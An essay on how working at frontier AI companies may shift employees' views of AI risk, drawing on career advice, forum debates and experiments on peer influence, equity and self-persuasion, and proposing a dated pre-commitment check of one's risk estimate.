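# Guarding against value drift and cultural capture while working at AI companies

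## The advice to employees and the objections to it

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Some of their employees took the job because they think AI could cause a catastrophe and hope to make one less likely from the inside. For instance, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. But working at a company can also change an employee's views. New employees spend their days among people who mostly believe in the company, earn high salaries and usually own a stake in its success. A few years later, they may judge the danger differently without having encountered any argument that justifies the change.

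Value drift is a gradual change in a person's values or judgement of risk that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. The term comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, where it often referred to donors and volunteers whose commitment faded over the years. Cultural capture means taking on a group's outlook through shared identity, status and daily contact, without bribery or a conscious bargain. The term comes from the study of regulation, where the legal scholar James Kwak used it to explain why financial regulators came to see the markets much as bankers did. The comparison with AI companies is loose, since a regulator ought to stand apart from the industry and an employee ought to help the employer, but employees could take on a company's outlook in the same way.

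Employees can change their minds at work without drifting. Staff at a frontier AI company see unreleased models and internal test results, and their colleagues may have better arguments than any they had heard before. An employee who joins expecting disaster and grows calmer may have learned something. The definition separates drift from learning by what the person would have endorsed beforehand. This is hard to apply because people whose views have drifted can usually give reasons too.

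*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) illustrates the problem. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026, partly from doubt that the company's existence made the world better. After three more months and hundreds of conversations with outsiders, Zarkesh's perspective had changed surprisingly far by Zarkesh's own account. The workplace may have kept it from changing sooner. But people in AI safety and the media have their own outlooks, which a newcomer can also absorb, and Zarkesh had reservations before leaving.

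### Which jobs, and on what terms

Much of the argument about taking such a job starts from 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (June 2023, substantially updated August 2024), a career review by a nonprofit that advises people who want their work to address large global problems. In a forum post of the same title presenting the update, Koehler (2024) explained that events in the intervening year had left 80,000 Hours more concerned about these employers, though it still thought some people should work for them. The review's summary changed slightly to match, from crediting "many roles" with high potential for reducing risk to crediting only "some roles".

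80,000 Hours' verdict is "it's complicated", but it sorts jobs fairly definitely. It thinks well of safety work, meaning work aimed at reducing the chance that AI systems cause serious harm, such as technical safety research, some governance research, internal safety policy, and the information security that protects models from theft. It expects the vast majority of other jobs at these companies to mainly speed up AI development. These include capabilities work (work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful), sales, fundraising, communications and HR. It advises readers to avoid all of these jobs unless they trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company. It gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the runner-up.

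Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, had put a harder line to the organisation's own podcast in an episode of April 2024, four months before the update. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* he called its guidelines on this point "very wrong". His objection is narrower than that sounds. He accepts a safety job at a company that the applicant has personally evaluated as doing legitimate safety work, provided that the work will not in effect end up as capabilities work. He also thinks a person could reasonably consider a position at Anthropic, on conditions: talk to the staff, evaluate what they are doing, argue for better practice once inside, and walk out immediately if the company asks for something that is not actually good. (In October 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, rated its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.)

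He rules out building frontier models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind in order to be a good influence there or to gain career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that a person can use later). His advice assumes that the applicant shares his view of the danger. He says himself that someone who thinks faster progress is good has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Rob Wiblin, the host, offered an argument for the plan that Mowshowitz rejects. Because far more people work on capabilities than on safety, one recruit would add proportionally little to capabilities and, after switching sides, proportionally much to safety. Mowshowitz disagreed, telling 80,000 Hours that the relevant group is the hundreds or low thousands of people who build the next frontier model. The companies will hire almost anyone who clears their high bar, he said, so a recruit adds to that group without displacing anyone.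 He guessed that the trade would be bad even if one equally able person joined each side at the same time, though he admitted that he had not thought about it much. He also objected on moral grounds that people should not do serious harm now in the hope of making up for it later, and he doubted that someone who planned to switch would still want to.

### Whether a person can expect to stay the same

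That last doubt concerns value drift. Mowshowitz thinks people who enter these companies absorb the culture far more than they expected, so nobody should be confident that their commitment to safety will survive several years of capabilities work. The default outcome, he told 80,000 Hours, is an employee who learns not to be too loud and waits for a moment that never comes. Wiblin was more optimistic about influence from within but largely agreed on this point. He said a person with a minority view always has a plausible reason to put off speaking until they have more standing, and by then may no longer believe what they had meant to say.

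Mowshowitz went further, saying that if someone took a capabilities job while thinking it harmful and was still there three years later, he would not believe them if they said their beliefs had stayed the same. Stock options would have given them an incentive to change their mind, their colleagues would have been enthusiasts, and they would have spent every day trying to advance the models. He did not say this of safety staff, but he did say more broadly that people who join corporations to build career capital will often not be the same person when they leave three years later. He allowed that a company as new as OpenAI might lack some of the usual faults.

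The three-year remark is weak evidence. Mowshowitz was giving his impression of people and organisations, without a count of how many had changed. He would also disbelieve any employee whose testimony could prove him wrong. And a company's workforce can become more relaxed because worried staff leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The remark is more convincing as a warning to someone who has not yet decided, because it then assumes only that people are bad at predicting how susceptible they are.

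80,000 Hours makes a milder version of the point. It says that people's jobs and the people around them shape their character and beliefs, and that some of those it consulted warned against working at frontier AI companies for that reason. It thinks "a total 180" is unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and it grants that good arguments from colleagues may improve a person's beliefs. But it worries about readers who join a company thinking that it takes the danger too lightly. If they are right, they would lose an accurate belief by drifting towards the company's view.

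The reassurance about a total reversal may be weaker than it looks, because serious compromise does not require one. Zarkesh describes how concern for safety can itself lead to compromise. Someone who believes that Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then more easily justify giving up a safety principle to stay at the frontier while still caring about catastrophe.

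### Precautions for those who go

80,000 Hours recommends three precautions to people who do take the job, and it most stresses contact with people outside the company. It advises employees to keep friends who work elsewhere and find ways to spend time with people who share their values and are trying to form accurate beliefs about the risks. A researcher might arrange to spend some working hours with an outside safety group. Part of the reason is that an employee who talks only to people whose income depends on the company's success hears no disinterested views.

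Employees should also consider whether their work will contribute to harmful hype. They should speak up when something makes them uncomfortable, but selectively, since objecting can hurt their chances of advancement. They should notice when a role changes so that it no longer has the effect they wanted. This can start during hiring, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for different ones.

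The remaining precaution is to be ready to quit. This means avoiding financial or psychological situations that would make leaving very hard, and constantly asking whether a switch is still possible and whether recent decisions have made it harder. Employees should also get some of their money and intellectual influences from outside the company.

All of this relies on the employee's own alertness. 80,000 Hours thinks these jobs suit people who are vigilant, prepared to leave, and less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. But applicants have to judge whether they fit that description, and Mowshowitz complains that they judge it badly. 80,000 Hours also tells readers to be willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful, but it doesn't ask them to write down in advance what would make them resign. They therefore have to decide using judgement that may have drifted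 since they started.

The advice appears to stand in 2026. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop advertising mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had advanced faster than its job board manager expected. That raises the priority of AI work in general but does not change the guidance on frontier companies. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells staff at these companies that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", and offers them career advice, but adds nothing about drift. As of September 2026, the career review still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update, though it had since been edited to include events from 2025.

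### The case against going at all

Holly Elmore, who argues publicly against training ever larger AI models, rejects sorting jobs and setting conditions altogether. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told employees who hope to improve a frontier AI company from within that they were deluded and should quit. Elmore argued that one worried recruit cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has duties to investors and is racing its rivals, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way." In 2016, Elmore had thought it worth placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, while the companies were small enough for a few recruits to affect their standards. Elmore said that chance had ended around the release of ChatGPT, because the companies now had a valuable product and a race to win.

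Elmore cares most about the harm outside the companies, where people stay quiet about the danger of AI because they have signed confidentiality agreements, want a company to hire them one day, or defer to friends who already work at one. If Elmore is right, cultural capture also affects people who have never worked for an AI company, and no precaution that employees take for their own sake would fix it.

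Joe Rogero, who also wrote in 2025 and also tells software engineers not to join AI companies, worries more about the work employees do than about how the job changes them. Rogero thinks that pressure to advance the frontier distorts what employees think and say, but that even a safety researcher who resists it will probably do harm. In Rogero's view, most safety research at these companies helps to sell the next model or gives cover for building it, and does not address the hardest part of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, the problem known as alignment. An employee who hopes to change the company's course would have to gain influence, avoid capture along the way, push against the company's economic incentives and then survive the backlash. Rogero has some sympathy for staying inside to sound an alarm, but expects companies to keep the crucial information among senior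 staff.

Personal safeguards cannot answer this argument, because even if they kept an employee's judgement intact, Rogero would still say that the employee should not be there. The safeguards matter to people who think that at least some of these jobs do good when a clear-headed person holds them, including 80,000 Hours and Mowshowitz.

The replies to Elmore mostly objected to the word "will" in the title. Owen Cotton-Barratt called the advice overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally, and said that inevitable corruption did not match his impression of the people concerned. He thought the pressure to stay silent weighed more on people who want jobs in AI policy than on those who deal with frontier companies, and that it was a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance. Working at a company can also give a person more expertise and a better platform.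 Google DeepMind had recently published work on safety and security, and Cotton-Barratt thought it would have had much less effect on public discussion if it had come from an unaffiliated group. Elmore cared less about such papers than about persuading the public that it is wrong to train bigger models before anyone knows they will be safe.

The commenter calebp listed other reasons to take a job, including well-resourced safety research, the chance to warn governments, influence on colleagues and money to donate, but didn't claim that these always outweigh the drawbacks. In the discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, another commenter thought that quitting could reduce a person's donations by $100,000 a year. Elmore replied that such people could earn comparable salaries elsewhere, and doubted that many of them donate at all. Nobody in the exchange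 had data on how often employees' views change. Elmore acknowledged leaving out much of the evidence for the post, and Cotton-Barratt was reporting an impression.

### A commenter's list of safeguards

The most practically useful reply for someone who has already accepted a job came from a commenter identified only as Jason. Jason took no position on Elmore's view that nobody should go, but drew two hypotheses from the post. The first is that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement. The second is that they overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. In support of the second, Jason argued that net influence across a group must be zero, because any influence one person exerts is received by someone else, yet almost everyone seems to think of themselves as a net influencer. This doesn't show who the net influencers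 are, but it does mean that a new recruit needs a particular reason to expect to be one.

Jason then asked how far four measures might protect a person who takes the job anyway:

- a plan for evaluating, as objectively as possible, whether the company is influencing them in the way Elmore describes;
- a standard of living well below the salary, with most of the excess put away, so that they never need the job to keep up their way of life;
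- enough friends and support outside the company that the fear of losing them is no reason to stay;
- public yellow lines and red lines.

A yellow line is an event, named in advance, that would make the employee seriously reconsider the job, and a red line is one that would make them resign or refuse. The measures on money and friends overlap with what 80,000 Hours recommends. The public lines go beyond it and address the weakness in being "ready to quit", because employees decide what would be intolerable before the job can change their judgment. The plan for checking one's own views is the least developed of the four measures. Jason added "What would this look like?" to it in brackets, and was open to the answer that nothing can meaningfully detect or prevent the change.

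## How colleagues, pay and equity can change a view of risk

An employee who wants to check for value drift needs some idea of what might cause it. Companies hire and keep people who believe in them. Colleagues influence one another, people with doubts put off voicing them, staff spend their days arguing the company's case, and most own part of the company. Economists have run experiments on some of these possible causes, or similar ones. None of the experiments studied staff at frontier AI companies, so they can show that a cause affects people in general, but not how strongly it affects those staff.

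### Who joins and who stays

People mostly apply to companies they think well of, and those who lose faith in their employer tend to leave sooner. As a result, a company's staff can be more confident in it than equally well-informed people elsewhere.

A newcomer who treats colleagues as a fair sample of expert opinion can misjudge what experts think. Suppose 1,000 researchers are qualified to work at a company and half of them think it reckless. If 5 percent of the worried half join and 20 percent of the others do, the company has 25 worried researchers and 100 confident ones. An undecided newcomer meets four confident experts for every worried one, and may conclude that most people who have looked closely at the matter are confident. But the four-to-one ratio comes entirely from who took the job. The newcomer can still learn from colleagues' reasons, but should give little weight to how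 many of them agree.

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Zvi Mowshowitz, Rob Wiblin argued that selection effects are a reason to join AI companies. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to work outside a single safety team, he said, the rest of the company will consist of people who dismiss the worry. Mowshowitz answered that no animal advocate would join a factory farm to argue for slightly bigger cages. Wiblin thought people at AI companies were easier to persuade than people in farming, because nobody really knows how dangerous AI is. If he is right, each worried recruit helps later newcomers hear a more representative range of views, though the recruit still has to work among colleagues whose views are skewed.

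### What the people nearby think

The best evidence on colleagues comes from Google, well before it was a frontier AI company. From April 2005 to September 2007, Google let its employees bet play money on questions such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a project would finish on time. Employees' winnings earned them raffle tickets for prizes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed the bets of the 1,463 people who took part.

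These employees were too optimistic about Google, overpricing outcomes that were good for the company by about 10 percentage points on average. On questions with two possible answers, they priced the better one as if it had a 46 percent chance, but it happened only about 20 percent of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Google's share price more than tripled over the period. The optimism appeared on matters that employees largely controlled, such as project completion and product quality, but not on demand or outside events. If the same holds at AI companies, staff would be least reliable when judging their own work, which for some of them means the safeguards on a model.

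People who sat near each other also made similar bets. An employee was 12 to 20 percent more likely to back an outcome if a colleague 10 feet away had already backed it. The similarity decreased with distance across a floor, and people on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities. Proximity probably caused the similarity, which could otherwise have come from managers seating like-minded people together. Cowgill and colleagues could test this because Google moved its American staff about every 90 days. Employees' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of people they had sat near three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of people they would sit near three months later.

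Neighbours who share good information will also make similar bets, so their agreement is not necessarily a fault. The questions were also side issues for most of the traders, who may have had no firm opinion about them beforehand. An employee who has worried about AI for ten years could be harder to influence.

The Google data are also evidence against the simple idea that people grow more optimistic the longer they stay. New hires were the more optimistic traders, longer-serving employees judged the odds better, and the bias shrank over the two and a half years. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a follow-up that added Ford and Koch Industries, found that long-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more profit. Members of a project's team and their friends still tended to be optimistic about it. Cowgill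 and Zitzewitz suggested that people may choose employers whose future they already feel good about, which fits the new hires' optimism better than drift does.

I would not expect the same correction at an AI company, though.

Google's traders found out every quarter whether they had been right, and those who did badly could learn from it or stop trading. An employee who underrates the chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't get regular feedback like this.

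### Objections put off

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin described people who put off raising an objection until they no longer believe it. He attributed the delay to intimidation, because an objector has to make a case that all their colleagues will hate. While they wait, they hear the majority's reasons every day without sharing their own.

Waiting may also make the objection less convincing. Mowshowitz said he could not take a warning about extinction very seriously from someone who worked beside him every day to build the thing they were warning about. On that view, years of capabilities work raise a person's standing in the company but make their eventual warning harder to believe. Silence can also mislead other doubters. If ten members of a team privately have doubts and are all waiting to speak, each one sees nine colleagues who seem content.

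Neither man offered data, and Wiblin acknowledged that someone in the right position might still have influence. The process would be hard to study because people whose belief has faded may not remember that they ever had an objection.

### Arguing the company's case

Many jobs at an AI company involve arguing for it. Policy staff write to governments, recruiters talk to candidates, and safety researchers may have to explain why a model is safe enough to release. Employees also defend their choice of job to friends. People who argue for a position tend to come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele tested this at four international debating competitions in *Self-Persuasion* (2021).

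The competitions suited the purpose because organisers assign debaters to a side at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance. The 473 debaters learned their motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered a survey just before they spoke. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

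After only fifteen minutes, debaters rated facts that helped their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win. After the debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no statistically significant difference.

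Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to preparation. Debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and did not account for having looked mainly for those. More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts but just as much in their confidence. The competitions' judges predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the debating community seems to know about the bias but still have it. An employee who has read about self-persuasion may not be immune either.

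The effects were modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. When debaters divided money between charities before the debate, their assigned side had no clear effect on what they gave, so their values may have changed less than their factual beliefs. Debaters were also surveyed within about an hour of preparing, and they argue different sides from one round to the next. An employee may argue the same side for years, and the experiment can't show whether that would deepen the effect or whether most of it would arrive in the first week.

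### Unvested and vested equity

Equity means the shares, options or share units that employees receive as part of their pay. It usually vests on a schedule, meaning that employees come to own it gradually, and they normally lose any unvested equity when they leave. Vested and unvested equity create different incentives.

Suppose an employee receives equity worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. Someone who leaves after 18 months keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million. This arrangement, known as "golden handcuffs", rewards staying, whatever the employee thinks of the company, and gives someone with doubts a motive to find them unconvincing until the next vesting date. If the share price doubles, leaving at 18 months means giving up $2.5 million. The incentive to stay weakens as the grant vests, unless the company makes a new one.

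After four years, the employee in the example owns the whole $2 million and can resign without losing any of it, although OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested equity at risk. But the employee still gains when the company does well, and a decision to delay a profitable model could cost them money. They have this incentive until they sell their shares, even if they leave the company first.

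Whether owning shares changes people's beliefs is a separate question from whether it gives them a motive. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) came close to testing the effect on beliefs among Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They randomly assigned 1,345 people to a control group or to a larger group, which they offered financial assets worth about $50 or $100. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, or in a few cases those of nearby countries, and participants could trade a little each week for up to seven weeks. Participants answered questions about politics in separate surveys and did not connect the surveys with the assets.

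The offer of assets cut support for parties sceptical of peace negotiations by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36 percent in the control group, and raised support for parties that favoured negotiations by 4 to 6 points, from 25 percent. The effect was at least as strong among the roughly one third of asset holders who had to cash out before election day. This suggests that participants weren't simply voting to increase the value of their own portfolios, although peace talks tend to raise share prices. Jha and Shayo concluded that owning and trading the assets had changed how people thought about the economic risks of conflict. Participants became more likely to follow financial news, and the effect on how they intended to vote was still visible a year later.

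Owning shares might likewise lead an AI company's employees to start following revenue, rivals and product launches, and they might keep doing so after selling the shares. But the experiment does not show whether this would make them more or less worried about catastrophe. The Israeli voters arguably learned something true about the cost of conflict, and their stakes were tiny compared with an AI researcher's.

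Google's prediction markets provide limited evidence that share prices affect optimism. Cowgill and colleagues found that when Google's shares did 2 percent better on one day, the markets' optimistic bias was 4.4 points larger the next. The increase faded after a day, so it looks more like a change of mood than of belief.

### How much equity matters beside everything else

One Anthropic employee thinks equity is blamed too much for bias. The employee was replying to a critic of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, who had asked how someone evaluating Claude could be comfortable with a large financial interest in the result. The employee held equity, had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and did not recall ever thinking about the equity's value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They admitted to many other biases, from the social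 environment, a stable high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. They considered equity a tiny fraction of the total, and thought that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably mattered ten times as much.

Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced. A further reply granted that friends and colleagues might distort judgement more than equity does, but still argued that employees should turn down the equity and also plan for the social pressure. That seems right, since a large bias does not make a smaller one harmless. But if the employee's ranking is correct, someone who gives up equity and changes nothing else has dealt only with the smaller bias.

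Employees who pledge their equity to charity also have an interest in the company's success. Another Anthropic employee explained that the company matches early employees' donations of equity three to one, on up to half of their holding, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gives $1 million of shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. Even someone who cares only about doing good then has a strong reason to want a high share price.

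Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now and to reconsider after learning more about the job. He gave weight to what he could donate, and also to his own security and freedom. He distinguished two ways equity could affect an employee's decisions. It might bias the employee's assessment of a model, or the employee might see the model's danger clearly and still prefer the choice that pays. Only the first is a change in a view of risk, and checking one's beliefs would not catch the second. Carlsmith also pointed out that an all-cash salary would not fully solve the problem, because employees can fear losing that too.

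### Concern that survives inside the companies

Despite these pressures, many people at the leading companies still admit to being worried. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing that development.

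akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They were not all safety researchers: the head of Anthropic's coding product signed, as did a recruiter and a salesperson. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passed on a rough count that put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The people who did not sign need not have been unconcerned, since the count came within a day or so of the launch and some may not have seen the statement.

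Signing may have required little sacrifice, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, complained that the statement played down the danger. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

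An employee who had fully adopted Anthropic's outlook could therefore have signed without conflict. A statement that the company opposed would be a much better test of independence. Still, 267 of the signatories withheld their names, so some people apparently saw a risk in speaking publicly even with their employers' approval. The list also records opinion at only one moment, so it cannot show whether the signatories were more or less worried before they took the job.

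## Outside friends and regular checks of one's views

Two of the proposed safeguards directly address an employee's beliefs. Friends outside the company offer evidence and opinions that colleagues may not. In a regular check, the employee compares their current view of the danger with the one they held before joining, and asks whether anything they have learned explains the difference.

### What outside friends can supply

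Friends outside the company let an employee hear from informed people who would not work there. They also make it easier to resign. Someone whose housemates, partner and weekend plans all come from the company would lose most of their social life by leaving, and may prefer not to notice reasons to go. 80,000 Hours expects outside friends to help an employee stay if that is the right choice and leave if it isn't.

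There is little evidence on how well this works. Zarkesh's change of view followed hundreds of conversations with outsiders, but only after Zarkesh had left Anthropic. Few employees could fit that many around a full-time job. A friend they see once a month also has far less opportunity to influence them than a colleague at the next desk.

The friends also need to be independent. In San Francisco or Berkeley, an Anthropic employee's outside friends may well work at OpenAI. They will happily criticise Anthropic, but they share the employee's interest in believing that building frontier AI is acceptable at all. Friends at safety nonprofits may depend on donors whose wealth comes from AI companies. If Anthropic employees give some of their matched equity to these nonprofits, the staff will also have reason to want Anthropic's share price to be high.

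80,000 Hours also has ties of this kind. Its career review links to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and a note discloses that Karnofsky cofounded Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. (Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which Joe Carlsmith left to join Anthropic.) None of this shows that the advice is slanted, and the review advises readers to avoid most jobs at these companies. But an employee who consulted 80,000 Hours, someone at Coefficient Giving and a researcher it funds would not be getting three independent opinions.

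An employee can judge a friend's independence by considering what that friend would lose if the company failed. A schoolteacher or a doctor might lose nothing, but might also know too little about AI to notice a bad argument. Few people both understand AI and have no stake in it, so an employee probably needs some friends who understand it and some who have no stake.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for friends to check an employee's views, because the evidence most likely to have changed the employee's mind, such as an unreleased model's test results, is often what they cannot discuss. A friend who hears "I've seen things that make me calmer" has no way to judge whether the calm is justified, and the employee may start to dismiss the friend as uninformed. Former colleagues know more but may also have to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff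 to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreements existed. Someone still working there could easily have mistaken a former colleague's silence for contentment.

### When the contact itself is in dispute

Employees can also get into trouble over what they tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

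The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak believed the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

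The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The dispute concerned professional contact with an evaluator, so it doesn't suggest that dinner with friends is risky. But employees who are unsure what they're allowed to share may avoid harmless conversations too.

Clear terms can reduce that uncertainty, and Carlsmith agreed on some with Anthropic before he started. He needs the company's approval to write publicly about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He expected some friction from informal pressure and lack of time, and said he would see being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave. An employee could ask for similarly clear terms about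 private conversations.

### A check, step by step

Employees who look for bias in their own thinking may miss it. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues named this problem the "bias blind spot". People in their studies thought they were less prone than other people to various biases. Participants who had rated themselves better than average mostly stood by their ratings even after reading how a bias could have inflated them. Employees therefore need something to compare their current views with, and the obvious candidate is a written record of their views from before they took the job.

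The forum commenter Jason, who proposed a plan for detecting the company's influence, asked what it would look like. It could look like this:

1. Before joining, and preferably before receiving an offer, the employee writes down a probability of catastrophe. They define the event and the period, give their main reasons, and describe what evidence would raise or lower the figure.
2. They give a dated copy to someone outside the company, so that they cannot later reword it or misremember it.
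3. The two of them set dates for comparing views, perhaps every six months. Otherwise the employee could keep postponing the check while work is busy.
4. On each date, the employee writes a new estimate with reasons before rereading the old one.
5. The employee then lists what they have learned since joining and how far each item should have moved the estimate. The outsider compares the records and asks about any change that the list does not explain.

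Suppose an employee's estimate falls from 20 percent to 8 percent in two years. The change is easiest to measure in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), because new evidence multiplies the odds. The odds fell from 0.25 (0.20 divided by 0.80) to about 0.087 (0.08 divided by 0.92), which is about 0.35 times the original.

The employee can name one important thing they learned, that a new model passed a demanding safety test. They think a model would pass such a test 90 percent of the time if no catastrophe were coming, and 72 percent if one were. Dividing 72 by 90 gives a factor of 0.8, which lowers the original odds from 0.25 to 0.20, or a probability of about 17 percent. The test can explain a fall from 20 percent to 17, but the rest of the fall, to 8 percent, is unexplained.

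The unexplained part isn't necessarily drift, because the original 20 percent may have been little better than a guess, or the employee may have learned things from daily work that are hard to put into words. The outsider can use the calculation only to decide where to start asking questions.

An employee can also explain away a fall that is really drift. Suppose they list five reassuring test results and give each a factor of 0.8. Together these would cut the odds from 0.25 to about 0.08, accounting for the whole fall. But multiplying the factors is valid only if each result adds new information, and five tests of one model by the same team may add little more than one test. The employee also chose the figures of 90 and 72 percent, and someone whose views have drifted may choose them too generously. They may remember the reassuring results better than the worrying ones, just as competitive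 debaters mostly thought up arguments for their own side.

The outsider can partly correct for this by assigning their own factors before hearing the employee's and by asking for evidence that points the other way. If the results are confidential, the outsider can at least compare the employee's factors with what the employee wrote, before joining, about how much such evidence should count.

An estimate that has stayed the same may need explaining too. If an employee still says 20 percent after learning something that should have doubled the odds, the estimate should now be about 33 percent. Checking only probabilities would also miss an employee who still sees the danger clearly but now cares less about it, so the original record should include how much risk the employee thinks a company may reasonably impose on other people.

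### Judging before knowing the pay

Experiments on conflicts of interest give the reason to write the record before an offer arrives. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and their commission depended on which one they recommended. They were more likely to give biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards. Gneezy and colleagues attributed this to self-deception, which lets advisers favour themselves and still feel ethical. Advisers find it harder to deceive themselves when they have already assessed the investments without knowing which one pays them.

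Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied the same problem in experiments with more than 9,000 advisers. One product gave the client a 60 percent chance of $2. The other gave either an 80 percent or a 40 percent chance, and each adviser saw one random draw from it as a clue to its odds. Advisers also earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the two products. When the clue and the commission favoured different products, 79 percent of advisers recommended the one that paid them if they learned about the commission first, compared with 62 percent if they saw the clue first. Advisers who saw both at once did no better than those who saw the commission first.

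Seeing the clue first helped, but most advisers still recommended the option that paid them more, even though the clue was simple and the sums were tiny. A candidate for a job at a frontier AI company knows more about the reward than these advisers did when they saw the clue, because everyone knows that the companies pay well. But the candidate can still commit to a view before there is a particular sum to lose. Once employed, they will know what they own whenever they make an estimate, so the early record is the only one that comes close to a blind judgement.

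Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose whether to see the clue or the commission first. Thirty percent paid to see the clue first when that cost money, and 41 percent paid to see the commission first when that cost a third of the commission. In a separate task, the advisers who preferred to see the commission first tended to give more selfish advice. If employees are similar, those who volunteer for regular checks will often be the least inclined to deceive themselves, so the checks may look more effective than they would be if everyone had them.

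The well-intentioned advisers still needed the protection. The experimenters overrode a quarter of the choices at random. Among advisers who had asked to see the clue first, those who had to see the commission first were 9 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them. An employee who wants to stay objective may likewise do better with a procedure than with good intentions alone.

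### Choosing who asks the questions

A scheduled check makes the employee accountable, meaning that they expect to justify their views to someone. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability for decades, told Beck (2017) that it nearly always influences people's decisions, "but it's not always good". *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know what the audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular answer, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

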